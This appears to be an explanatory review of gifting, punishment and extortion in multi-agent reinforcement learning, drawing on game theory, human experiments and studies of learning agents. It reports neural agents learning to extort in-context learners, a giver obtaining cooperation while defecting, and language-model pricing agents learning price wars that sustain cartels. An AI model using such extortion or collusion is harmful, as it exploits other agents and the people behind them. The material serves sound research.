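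With the fixed budget of 40 that Lupu and Precup used, a giver can reward 20 acts of compliance at 2 each before it has nothing left to withhold. A penalty uses up nothing while the recipient complies. Whether a threat is worth making also depends on whose resources are used up.

The two methods can also affect the group's total reward differently. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models agents that give up some of their own payoff to raise or lower another's. In this model, rewarding adds to the total when the recipient gains more than the rewarder gives up, while punishing always reduces it because both agents lose and no one gains. But in the design by Schmid and colleagues, the penalizer collects the penalty, so the total stays the same. And once the recipient has learned, a perfectly effective penalty no longer reduces the total,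 because it is never imposed.

### Does the same lesson mean the same wrong?

Even if a withheld gift and a penalty have the same effect on a learner, that doesn't make both of them threats. In the Escape Room, one agent is paid to pull the lever. Once its critic has settled, staying put gives that agent a negative error, just as it would under a penalty. If a negative error were enough to make something a threat, almost any payment for a service would be one, including the salesman's holiday.

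Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on how the refusal outcome compares with a baseline, which the formula leaves out. If the baseline is a world without gifts or penalties, (2, 0) is an offer and (0, −2) is a threat, but if it is a customary gift of 2, both are threats. The formula uses only C − D, so it gives the same result in every case. Someone who thinks withholding can be coercive needs an argument for a particular baseline, which the learning rule doesn't provide.

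The equivalence undermines one reason for trusting gift-only channels, the idea that agents have less control over each other without penalties. If the recipient cannot leave and the required difference in reward is within the cap, a giver can get the same behaviour by withholding gifts as by imposing penalties.

The critic's estimate could be treated as the baseline, since a recipient does worse than the critic predicted when an expected gift doesn't come. But the estimate is in the algorithm to reduce noise. Replacing it with any other number that doesn't depend on the chosen action, such as 0 or 700, would leave the average policy-gradient update unchanged, though it might make learning much noisier. A new critic may also start with an arbitrary prediction. If it happened to predict 5, a first gift of 2 would count as a loss of 3.

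Using the estimate this way would also make the verdict depend on the recipient's software. Yang and colleagues' recipients had no critic in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adding one would not change anything the giver did, so it's hard to see how it could turn an offer into a threat. The estimate has no moral significance in itself, but it may still be useful evidence of what the recipient had been getting, which makes it a candidate for measuring a baseline.

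Prediction errors might matter morally if they are how a learner feels, but they seem incomplete as an account of harm. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) proposes that an agent's happiness is its prediction error, which implies that an unexpectedly withheld gift of 2 and an unexpected penalty of 2 make the recipient equally unhappy. But the paper also treats reward itself as the agent's pleasure, and the penalized recipient has less of that. It shows that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has zero expected happiness, so a recipient that perfectly predicts a lifetime of penalties would on average be as happy as one that perfectly predicts a lifetime of gifts. Other accounts give a different answer. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, notes that adding a constant to every reward affects models of emotion based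 on the estimated return but not those based on prediction errors.

Even if prediction errors did hurt, that would not show that the giver had made a threat. A customer who mistakenly believed a salesman was offering her a free holiday may be as upset when she learns it isn't free as if someone had fined her, but he has still only made her an offer.

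## When does it pay to threaten to withhold gifts?

Withholding a gift can steer a recipient as effectively as a penalty, but the giver gains only if compliance is worth more to it than the gifts it has to give. In a one-shot game where all agents act and give simultaneously, meeting that condition is not enough for the giver to gain.

### Why nobody gives in a single round

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* proves this for zero-sum gifting, with any number of players and any payoffs. Each player chooses an action and a gift of zero or more, and the other players share the gift equally. A player's total is then

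total = payoff from the game − own gift + share of the others' gifts

If everyone else's choices and the player's own action are fixed, the player's gift affects only the second term, so cutting it from 5 to 0 raises the total by 5. That holds whatever the others do, so every action with a gift attached is strictly worse than the same action without one. In an equilibrium no player can gain by changing only its own choice, so nobody gives. With all gifts at zero, the totals equal the original payoffs, and the equilibria are those of the original game. The paper states the result for players that don't randomize, but it also holds for players that do, because no equilibrium puts any probability on a choice that is strictly worse than another.

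In the Escape Room, the agent at the door would gain 8 if it could get the other agent to pull the lever by giving it 2. But if it has to choose its gift at the same moment the other agent decides whether to pull, it does better by giving nothing, since it gets 10 instead of 8 if the other pulls and 0 instead of −2 if the other doesn't. The other agent can therefore expect no gift and leaves the lever alone.

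The proof assumes that giving reduces the giver's own reward. Under Lupu and Precup's fixed budget it doesn't, so the giver is indifferent between giving and withholding. The proof also assumes that the giver cannot commit to making its gift depend on the recipient's action. A giver that makes a binding commitment to such a schedule in advance can earn its 8 in a single round. Without that commitment, a giver that sees the lever move before deciding would still do better to keep the 2.

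Threatening to withhold gifts can also pay in repeated play, because a gift in one round can affect what the recipient does in the next. The paper notes that equilibria may then appear "where one agent's policy is contingent on receiving a gift". In its small test, two agents played ten rounds of the Stag Hunt, each seeing the other's last action. They learned to hunt together in 19.7% of 1,024 runs with gifting and in none without it. The paper doesn't report whether any agent withheld gifts to influence the other.

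### Extortion with nothing but gifts

Suppose that in each round two players can each give up 1 point to give the other 3. Biologists call this the donation game. If both give, each gets 2, and if neither gives, each gets 0. If only one gives, it loses 1 and the other gets 3. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though neither player can take points from the other and a player loses points only by giving.

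In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found strategies for repeated games like this one that guarantee a player a larger share of the gains. The player needs to remember only the last round. The following is one such strategy for the donation game, derived with their formula.

| Last round | Extortioner got | Partner got | Chance that the extortioner gives now |
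|---|---|---|---|
| Both gave | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner gave | −1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Only the partner gave | 3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Neither gave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner's chance of giving is the sum of 0.3 if it gave last round and 0.5 if its partner did. A gift from the partner raises the chance of a return gift in the next round by 0.5. That return gift raises the chance of another in the round after by 0.3, and so on. On average, the partner gets back 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.045 + … = 5/7 of a gift for each one it gives. It gives up 1 and receives 3 × 5/7 = 15/7, a net gain of 8/7 per gift.

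A partner that gives in every round therefore averages 8/7, about 1.14. The extortioner receives 3 every round and gives in five rounds out of seven, so it averages 16/7, about 2.29. If the partner never gives, the extortioner's gifts soon stop and both end up averaging 0. Two players that always gave would average 2 each. So the partner does better than it would with no giving and worse than it would under full reciprocity, and whether the extortion helps or harms it depends on which of these is the baseline.

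The extortioner averages exactly twice as much as its partner however the partner plays. Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, which is why people call these strategies zero-determinant. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a simpler proof, which we can apply to this example. We subtract what the extortioner did last round, counting a gift as 1 and no gift as 0, from its chance of giving now. The four rows of the table give −0.2, −0.7, +0.5 and 0. Each is a tenth of the difference between the extortioner's payoff and twice the partner's. After both gave, for instance, the difference is 2 − 2 × 2 = −2, and a tenth of that is −0.2. Because a chance of giving has to stay between 0 and 1, these changes average out to zero over many rounds. The difference between the extortioner's payoff and twice the partner's must therefore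 average zero too.

The partner can't escape the threat by remembering more rounds. Press and Dyson show that against a player who looks back only one round, any strategy with a longer memory does exactly as well as some strategy with a shorter memory.

The number 2 in this example is the extortion factor. An extortioner can set a higher factor by returning fewer gifts. With a factor of 10, it returns 13 gifts for every 31 it receives, so it gets 2.58 per round and its partner gets 0.26. As the factor grows, the return approaches one gift for every three, where the partner only breaks even and has no reason to give. With a factor of 1, the agent returns one gift for each it receives, and both can get 2.

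This analysis uses long-run averages, but reinforcement learners usually discount future rewards. A partner gives up reward when it makes a gift and gets the return later, so with the strategy in the table it gains from giving only if its discount factor is above 5/9. Yang and colleagues used 0.99, which is far above that.

Press and Dyson expected the strategy to work best on an "evolutionary" player, one that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score without considering what the other player is trying to do. A standard reinforcement learner fits that description. They simulated such a player against an extortioner with a factor of 5, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. The player changed its behaviour in small steps towards whatever raised its score. In every run it ended up cooperating fully, scoring about 1.59 to the extortioner's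 3.94. They had no proof that this always happens, and they wrote the extortioner's strategy by hand, so the simulations don't show whether neural agents would find such strategies themselves.

Press and Dyson also found another kind of control that may matter more for gift channels. A player can fix its partner's average payoff at any level between the payoff for mutual defection and the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the donation game, a player that gives with probability 2/3 after receiving a gift and 1/3 after receiving none holds its partner's average at 1. Each gift costs the partner 1 and raises its chance of receiving a gift worth 3 by 1/3, so giving doesn't change its average payoff. By slowly moving that level up and down, the player could reward the partner for any behavior the player chose, such as "some arbitrary property of his last 1,000 moves", which is Press and Dyson's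 example. A player that controls only gifts therefore isn't limited to extracting gifts in return.

### The extortioner has to be stubborn

Once its partner gives every round, the extortioner could get 3 instead of 2.29 by never giving again. A partner that keeps learning would then stop giving too, and both would drop to 0. As Hilbe and colleagues put it, extortioners need to be stubborn. One that learns quickly will abandon extortion for the higher immediate payoff.

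Extortion also needs a partner who isn't an extortioner. If two extortioners with a factor of 2 meet, each has to earn twice what the other earns, which is possible only if both earn nothing. Hilbe and colleagues compared extortion with four well-known strategies in the donation game, including tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. None of the equilibria contained an extortioner. When they simulated evolution in a single population, extortion did well only if the population was very small, up to about ten players with their settings.

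Simulations with two separate populations gave a different result. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them, with the symbionts evolving faster. The symbionts gained at first because they adapted quickly to their hosts. In the long run the hosts evolved to extort the symbionts and, with one set of parameters, got more than 90% of the gains on average.

If this carries over to learning agents, the agent with the lower learning rate has the advantage, and so does one that its designer has stopped training. This extrapolates from a model of natural selection, in which individuals copy or replace one another, whereas learners follow gradients. But the reason for the advantage seems general, since a side that adjusts has to adapt to the behavior of one that doesn't.

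### The promise is harder to believe than the threat

A giver and a punisher lose reward at different times. Suppose a gift of 2 reduces the giver's reward by 2, and a penalty of 2 reduces the punisher's reward by 1.

| | Cost if the recipient complies | Cost if the recipient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional gift | 2 | 0 |
| Costly penalty | 0 | 1 |

*Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2009) centers its comparison of rewards and punishments in law on this difference and notes that punishment is cheaper to administer when most people comply.

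The difference also affects what a recipient has reason to believe. A punisher has to give up 1 after the refusal, so the recipient may doubt that it will punish. A giver saves 2 by withholding, so the recipient has no reason to doubt that it will withhold. The recipient may instead doubt the promise to give, since a giver that already has what it wanted would save 2 by breaking it.

Economists have studied that problem in employment, where firms often pay bonuses that no court would enforce. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, show that such a promise can hold if continuing the relationship is worth enough to the two sides together. Suppose two agents play the Escape Room repeatedly in the same roles, and the agent at the lever stops pulling for good if the giver ever fails to pay. A giver that keeps the 2 loses 8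 in every later round, so it does better to pay if its discount factor is above 0.2. If the open door were worth only 2.5 to the giver, it would lose just 0.5 per later round and would need a discount factor above 0.8.

MacLeod and Malcomson also found that once the total gain is large enough, any division of it between firm and worker can be self-enforcing. A giver that takes nearly all of the gain can therefore be as believable as one that splits it fairly.

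Withholding saves the giver this round's gift, but a giver that keeps withholding after a refusal also loses whatever the recipient would have done in return. In the donation game, after a round in which neither player gives, the extortioner gives nothing until its partner does. If one more gift would have persuaded its partner to give, the extortioner loses an average of 16/7 per round by waiting. *Credible Commitments*, a lecture on strategy in international relations, describes threats that fail to influence the opponent as harmful to whoever makes them. Unlike a single refusal, a long refusal to give fits that description.

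A punisher can also reuse its threat. *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2010) observes that when a party complies, the punishment remains available for the next threat, whereas a reward is used up.

Recipients have some protection when other agents can only give rewards. Suppose an act would lower the recipient's reward by 5 and raise the giver's by only 1. Threatening a penalty of 6 for refusal would get the recipient to comply, and if the threat worked, the punisher would never have to impose the penalty. With gifts, the giver would have to give up more than 5 to gain 1. So if a gift reduces the giver's reward by its full value, a giver that starts from no gifts can profit only from acts that benefit it more than they harm the recipient.

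That protection disappears if the giver would have given the reward anyway. If it already gives 6 every round for some other reason, it can make the gift conditional on the act without giving any more. The recipient does better by complying, since it ends up with 1 instead of 0, and the giver gains 1. But if the recipient refuses, the giver has to withhold the gifts and lose whatever benefit they were bringing it.

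The protection is also weak where designers let agents give gifts without losing any reward of their own. LIO givers could do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, so one could give up to its cap in return for an act that barely benefits it. This also makes the promise of a gift easier to believe, because the giver gains nothing by breaking it.

### Wages that make dismissal hurt

Employers ordinarily discipline workers through positive payments alone. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) models a firm that can't watch its workers all the time. A worker who shirks avoids the unpleasantness of effort, but the firm may catch and fire her. If she could get an equally good job the next day, she would lose nothing by being fired, so she would shirk. The firm therefore pays more than the going wage, so that being fired would leave her worse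 off.

In their model, a worker makes an effort only if the chance of getting caught shirking, multiplied by the loss from dismissal, is at least the cost of the effort. If effort costs her 10 a month and a shirker has a one-in-five chance of getting caught each month, losing the job must cost her at least 50. The firm imposes this loss without taking money from her, by no longer giving her more than she could get elsewhere.

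If every firm raises its pay, a fired worker can again expect the same wage elsewhere. But higher wages also lead firms to hire fewer people, and in the model the resulting unemployment is what makes dismissal costly. Unemployment benefits reduce that cost, so firms have to pay more to get the same effort.

Similar limits should apply to a gift channel. If two givers would each give 2 for the same service, one that withholds its gift loses the recipient to the other. A third agent that rewarded recipients whenever a giver cut them off would weaken the giver in the way that benefits weaken a firm. A giver has most power when it is the only one, as it is in the two-agent experiments that researchers usually run.

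Shapiro and Stiglitz also considered a penalty, a bond that the worker hands over at the start and forfeits if she shirks. Their main objection was that the firm could falsely accuse her and keep the bond. The channel by Schmid and colleagues creates the same temptation, since the penalizer collects what the other agent loses. Delayed gifts have a similar flaw. A firm that promises higher pay after years of good work gains by firing the worker just before the raise. A giver saves by withholding, which makes its threat believable but also gives it a motive to withhold from a recipient that has complied.

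### What people do when a partner extorts them

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested extortion on 60 students at two German universities. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing how long the game would last or what sort of opponent they had. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30, and mutual defection paid each €0.10. If only one player cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got €0.50. Two of the programs extorted, one strongly and one mildly. The other two were generous. They always cooperated after mutual cooperation, sometimes cooperated after a defection, and were designed never to earn more than their partner.

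The extorting programs earned more than their human partners, as the theory guarantees, but less than the generous programs. They earned €0.192 and €0.208 per round, while the generous programs earned €0.235 and €0.237. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extorting programs and in 67.7% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extorting programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

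The strong extortioner's chances of cooperating imply that a student who always cooperated would have earned about €0.19 per round, and the program about €0.37. The program actually earned roughly half of that €0.37. Against the strong extortioner, a student who cut cooperation by 10% lowered their own payoff by €0.011 per round and the program's by €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues describe this as punishment by withholding, which is in effect the method the extortioner used on the students.

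The researchers thought fairness was a better explanation than 60 rounds being too short for the students to learn that cooperating would earn them more. They noted that the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar financial incentives, and that more than half of the participants said a concern for equality had affected their choices.

Later evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people knew they were playing a computer and played for longer. Once they had learned, they cooperated about as much with extorting programs as with generous ones, and the extorting programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extorting programs ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given.

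That experiment is probably the better guide to reinforcement learners, which train for thousands of rounds. The resistance in the 2014 experiment came from motives that a standard learner lacks. Unless a designer adds a concern for fairness to the reward, a learner has no reason to give up reward to punish an unfair partner.

People also extort without a program's help when their position allows it. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to get the larger share but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In other games, the attempt just destroyed cooperation. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* gave some players a stronger position than their partners. In a version where players could lose their place in the group, 13 of the 29 stronger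 players behaved as extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, whereas both sides averaged 22.1 when the stronger player didn't extort. The sample is small, and because players chose whether to extort, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Recipients that hold out

A partner can sometimes make extortion unprofitable by refusing to adapt to it. Suppose the partner in the donation game always gives after receiving a gift, and gives 30% of the time after receiving none. Against the extortioner with a factor of 2, this partner gives in 60% of rounds and the extortioner in about 43%. The extortioner averages 1.37 and the partner 0.69. If the extortioner lowered its factor to 1, both would end up giving every round and averaging 2, so a self-interested extortioner does best to stop extorting.

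*Outlearning extortioners* argues that strategies that hold out against extortion, which it calls unbending, can foster fairness and cooperation. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) extends the idea to populations in which players interact with their neighbors.

Holding out works only on an extortioner that can change its strategy. While it waits, the partner in the example gets 0.69 instead of the 1.14 it could get by giving in. Press and Dyson imagined an extortioner who has set her strategy and "gone to lunch". Resisting her only lowers the partner's payoff. If she is still watching, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

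An ordinary reinforcement learner is poorly equipped to win that contest. Its updates follow its own reward, and against a fixed extortioner its reward rises as it gives more. Training would therefore teach it to give in, even though holding out could have made the extortioner change its strategy. To hold out, it would need a fixed policy, a reward that penalized unfairness, or a model of how the extortioner learns.

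## Have learning agents been seen to use gifts this way?

Some agents have learned to reward a partner for complying and give almost nothing for refusing. In 2026, neural networks also learned to extort a partner in a repeated game. But the gifting experiments don't show an agent making an existing gift conditional, which is the case most like a threat.

The main experiments with gift channels date from 2020 and 2021, which is old for this field, and they used small networks. Larger models may learn different behavior.

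### A giver that defects while its partner cooperates

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, which could receive gifts but not give them. Across 20 runs, the ordinary learner learned to cooperate while the LIO agent defected. Their joint reward was near −3, compared with −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. When both were LIO agents, both learned to cooperate.

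The game itself gives 0 to a lone defector and −3 to its partner, so the figure of −3 leaves out gifts and doesn't show how well the recipient did overall. By the difference formula, if the giver rewards only cooperation, any gift between 1 and the cap of 3 would produce the same joint reward.

| Gift for cooperating | Recipient's total | Giver's total (gifts free) | Giver's total (if it had to pay for gifts) |
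|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 1 | Just over −2 | 0 | Just under −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

With the smallest gift, the recipient gets barely more than the −2 it would get if both defected, and the giver takes almost all of the gain. With the largest gift, both agents get 0, which is 1 more than the recipient would get from mutual cooperation.

Gifts were free in this experiment, so the giver had no reason to keep them small. In Yang and colleagues' proof, every update raises the gift for cooperating, and the same calculation applies when the partner is an ordinary learner. The gifts may therefore have ended up well above the minimum needed for cooperation. The experiment is good evidence that a giver can learn to obtain cooperation without cooperating itself, but weak evidence that the recipient ended up badly off.

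It is even weaker evidence of a threat. A recipient that refused would have gotten −2, the same as if neither agent had ever given anything and both had defected. The giver offered something new and had no established gift to take away.

Because gifts are not deducted from the giver's reward, the giver also looks more successful than it otherwise might. If they were deducted, it would do better than under mutual defection only with a gift below 2. Yang and colleagues report that training is sensitive to the weight on the penalty for giving. The penalty pushes gifts towards zero from the start of training, while the benefit appears only after the recipient has learned from them. If the weight is too large, the agent stops giving before it can discover that gifts work.

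### A condition that fades once the partner complies

The Escape Room shows more clearly which actions LIO agents reward. Yang and colleagues sorted the agents by whether they ended training as lever pullers or door users, then measured the gifts each group had received for each action. Lever pullers received gifts for pulling the lever and negligible amounts for anything else, so the givers had learned to reward compliance and withhold gifts after refusal. The pairs came close to the best possible joint reward of 9.

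In Cleanup, two LIO agents divided the work. One cleaned the river, and the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. To find out what the harvester was rewarding, Yang and colleagues tested it at several points in training against three scripted partners. One moved around the river without cleaning, one cleaned successfully, and one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste.

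After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 training episodes, the harvester gave significantly more reward for successful cleaning than for a miss. After 40,000, it was rewarding misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that its real partner had learned to clean reliably by then, so the harvester may have "forgotten" the difference.

Several features of LIO make this plausible. A giver learns the effect of rewarding failure only when its partner fails. The penalty for giving applies only to gifts the agent makes, so it also does little to correct a gift for something that rarely happens. If the harvester gives 1 for every shot and its partner misses once in 100, misses account for only 1% of its giving. The gift function's inputs may also matter, because they show directly which agents fired the beam, but whether the beam hit any waste must be inferred from an image.

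The blurred condition may not change the partner's behavior at once. A cleaner that never misses on purpose can't discover that misses are now rewarded. If a cleaner does discover this, the gift gives it less reason to clean. Near episode 30,000, one agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a while, which Yang and colleagues link to exploration and gifts for the wrong actions.

One suggested remedy is to keep enough random behavior in training that the giver continues to see refusals. In the Escape Room, where the gifts stayed well targeted, the share of random moves never fell below 10% with two agents or 30% with three. In Cleanup it fell to 5%. The two games differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the random moves kept the gifts well targeted.

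### Agents that treat giving as an ordinary action

Agents find gifts much harder to use without LIO's method of tracing how a gift changes what the recipient learns. Yang and colleagues also gave standard learners an extra action that sent a reward to another agent. These learners sometimes solved the Escape Room, but results varied widely between runs. Standard training credits an action with the rewards that follow in the same episode, but a recipient may need many episodes to respond to a gift.

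Lupu and Precup found that giving faded under all three of their rules in Harvest, which left their ten agents with no gifts to withhold. The agents used deep Q-networks, which are neural networks trained by Q-learning. Agents with a budget still chose the gift action occasionally at the end, but only as a way of doing nothing once the budget had run out.

Gifting changed how some agents learned. Without gifting, the agents overharvested between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500, and their returns collapsed. They recovered by using the tagging beam to keep some rivals out of play. Agents with either kind of gifting budget went through the same collapse. Agents with zero-sum gifting saw their returns dip only slightly and reached their best performance by about episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

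Tagging, rather than giving, explains a large part of the result. Early in training, the agents often acted at random, so they sometimes gave by accident. Under zero-sum gifting, an accidental gift reduced the giver's reward by 1 if anyone was in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to tag those in front of them partly to avoid this loss. The gifting and tagging beams had the same range, so practice with one also helped with the other. Zero-sum agents removed more rivals early in training, although during most of the collapse period they fired only about a quarter as often as agents without gifting.

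So although gifts could only add reward, they gave agents a new reason to use the beam, a harmful action separate from gifting. Lupu and Precup don't show any agent using the beam to enforce a demand, and their agents could not recognize a rival that had refused earlier. But because the beam was always available, a result from Harvest can't show what agents would do if withholding gifts were their only means of pressure.

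Another test hints at conditional giving. Lupu and Precup ran saved copies of their agents with both beams disabled. Copies of the zero-sum agents saved between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 harvested more sustainably than the others, sometimes leaving isolated apples alone. The agents' rate of giving had leveled off over the same period of the original training. Lupu and Precup believe the agents had been using gifts to encourage restraint. Such gifts would be conditional, but the overlap in timing doesn't show that agents gave in response to restraint or stopped giving in response to greed. Each gift was also split among everyone in range, so a greedy agent could receive as much as a restrained one beside it.

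More recently, Kölle and colleagues found the same decline in giving. They ran each method 15 times, with 2,000 episodes of 50 rounds in each run. The agents saw what both players had done in the last round, so a giver could have tied its gift to its partner's last move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, zero-sum givers quickly stopped giving and ended in mutual defection. Agents with a fixed budget gave more often and cooperated for brief periods. They also had early periods of unequal rewards, which Kölle and colleagues interpret as exploitation. The study measured how often agents gave, which can't show whether the gifts depended on compliance.

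### Why more cooperation doesn't prove that gifts were conditional

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, gifting led agents to hunt together in 19.7% of runs of the repeated Stag Hunt, compared with none without it. Conditional gifts might seem to explain this difference.

The paper's single-round results suggest a simpler explanation. With the same payoffs, gifting raised the share from 8.6% to 21.4%, even though the agents had no earlier round to observe and so couldn't make gifts depend on what a partner had done. Gifts helped because they worked as insurance. An agent that hunts alone gets −6, but it gets 4 if its partner happens to send a gift of 10. A few such gifts early in training can keep an agent hunting until its partner joins in.

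Insurance of this kind could also explain the result in the repeated game. To find out whether the gifts in that game were conditional, researchers would have to make one agent forage and record whether its partner stopped giving.

### Learned extortion without a gift channel

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that neural agents can learn to extort. The agents played 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with no channel for gifts. Each got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it got −1 and the other got 2.

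These are the payoffs of a donation game in which a player can give up 1 so that the other gets 2, so the experiment tests extortion by withholding even though the gifts are moves in the game.

Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against randomly generated opponents, each following a simple rule based on the last round. The agent read the whole history of the game and learned to adapt to its opponent within 100 rounds without any change to its network's weights, an ability called in-context learning. They then froze the agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by exploiting its tendency to adapt, drawing it into unfair cooperation.

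The size of the advantage depended on the training method. With a method that plans by predicting future rounds, the extortioner averaged about 0.9. With a standard method that trains a policy and a critic, the new agent averaged about 1.25, more than the 1 available from mutual cooperation. Its partner could then have averaged at most 0.5, by giving every round and receiving a gift in three rounds out of four. Weis and colleagues suspect that this second agent found a complex way to exploit its partner's network, so its higher score may not come from regular extortion.

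They also used the planning method to train two extortioners against each other. Two extortioners with fixed strategies would both end up with nothing, but these agents could adapt. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within an episode, and training then reinforced the change until both cooperated. Pairs trained with the standard method also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection.

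The LIO experiments show a similar pattern. When only one agent could shape the other's behavior, the agents settled on an unequal division of the game's rewards, and when both could, they cooperated. This gives some reason to think that giving every agent the same means of influence would protect recipients, but the evidence comes from two-player games between similar agents. In a market with one large giver and many small recipients, the recipients might have no comparable way to influence the giver.

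The extortioner's partner was also an easy target because its weights were frozen. It could adapt during an episode but could not learn over many episodes to resist. Weis and colleagues note that foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots, also learn in context. Such models might be extorted in the same way, but the experiment tested only much smaller networks.

### Threats that agents rarely get to practise

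An agent may fail to learn even a profitable threat if it hardly ever tries carrying it out. Tran and Yu (2026) studied this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, using small language models that set prices for competing firms. Two firms can both earn more by keeping prices high, but each has an incentive to undercut the other. Prices stay high only if undercutting brings a response that makes it unprofitable.

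In one experiment, a scripted rival cut its price by 10–25% in about half the periods. The agent could deter the rival for ten periods by starting a price war, which meant setting an even lower price. The war reduced the agent's profit at first but paid off later if it began early in an episode. None of the language models learned to do this unaided, and they learned to match the rival's cuts instead.

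The reason was that the models rarely tried a price war. In each of nine runs, the model started one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut. The training method compared several attempts and reinforced the better ones, so it could not reinforce a response that appeared in none of them. Simpler Q-learners, which tried every price, learned to start price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience. With the same amount of experience as the language models, they learned to do so in only one of 50 runs.

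Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the agent's responses with a price war and trained the agent as if it had chosen the war itself. The agent learned to start price wars in all four runs of their main model, but in three it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced one. When copies of the agent settled at a price that had not come up in training, most did not respond to a price cut with a price war.

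Training with a partner that never cuts prices first leaves the same gap in experience. Tran and Yu trained agents against a rival that copied their last price. The agents learned to keep prices high, but they did not learn to punish cuts because they never encountered one. When Tran and Yu paired each agent with its own copy and forced one to cut its price, the other did not respond. Such pairs could earn the same profits as pairs that did punish cuts, so profits alone can't distinguish the two.

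This finding carries over to gifts only in part. A price war is an unusual action that lowers the agent's profit, whereas an agent can withhold a gift by doing nothing. An agent new to gifting will therefore withhold often enough, but it may not try giving reliably after compliance until the recipient learns to expect the gift. This fits the experiments in which gifts faded before the agents found a use for them.

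Once the recipient complies nearly every time, the giver gets plenty of practice at giving but almost none at withholding, as in Cleanup. A conditional gift can fail early because the giver doesn't give enough, or weaken later because the giver no longer sees the recipient refuse.

A designer can avoid the second problem by fixing the rule instead of having agents learn it. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) did this with penalties. Its agents first learned to recognize which actions harmed them, and that part of the network stayed fixed while they learned to play the game. A formula written by the researchers set the chance and size of each penalty. Punishment became rare as the agents trained together and learned to avoid penalties, but the rule for applying it did not depend on continued practice.

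Tang and colleagues also tested penalties that did not depend on bad behavior. They replaced the trained recognizer with a random one, so agents penalized more or less arbitrary actions. In a two-player game in which agents could take coins meant for each other, the joint reward fell from 24.6 to about 0. A penalty influenced the other agent usefully only when it depended on the right action. Tang and colleagues leave open how their method would work alongside rewards.

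### The comparison still missing for gifts

None of these gifting experiments isolates the effect of withholding. They compare agents that can give with agents that can't, but the ability to give also changes the total reward, the risk of trying something new and the information agents receive. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to keep the amount of giving constant and change only whether the gifts depend on compliance.

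An experimenter could adapt the Escape Room for this by giving both agents fixed roles and making every episode the same length. The giver would start by adding 2 to the recipient's reward in each episode, whatever the recipient does. Once the recipient's critic has adjusted to this extra reward, the experimenter would divide the pairs into four groups.

- In the first group, the gift of 2 continues unconditionally.
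- In the second, the giver pays 2 only if the recipient pulls the lever.
- In the third, each recipient receives the same gifts at the same times as a partner in the second group, whatever it does itself.
- In the fourth, the unconditional gift continues, but the giver imposes a penalty of 2 if the recipient doesn't pull the lever.

If withholding is what changes behavior, recipients in the second group should learn to pull the lever and those in the third should not, even though both groups receive the same total in gifts. The second and fourth groups should learn to comply at about the same speed. Pulling the lever reduces a recipient's reward by 1, so in either group that reward would fall from 2 per episode to 1 if the recipient complies and to 0 if it refuses.

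That design would show how recipients respond to a withheld gift, but not whether a giver learns to withhold one. To test that, the experimenters would have to let the giver start learning its gift function after the unconditional period and deduct every gift from its reward. The open door is worth 10 to the giver, so making the old gift conditional would raise its total from −2 to 8 once the recipient complied. The experimenters would also have to keep forcing occasional refusals after training, to find out whether the giver still withheld the gift or had learned to give it even when the recipient refused.

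## Is it a threat to withhold a gift the recipient has come to expect?

If a giver attaches a condition to an established gift, whether that is a threat depends on the baseline. An example with fixed numbers shows how.

Two agents pick apples on neighboring ground. Without gifts, the recipient gets 4 per round and the giver gets 3. For a long time, the giver hands the recipient 2 every round and asks for nothing in return. Then it hands over the 2 only if the recipient cedes a patch of ground worth 1 per round to the recipient and 4 to the giver.

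| | Recipient | Giver |
|---|---|---|
| No gifts | 4 | 3 |
| Unconditional gift of 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Conditional gift, recipient cedes the patch | 5 | 5 |
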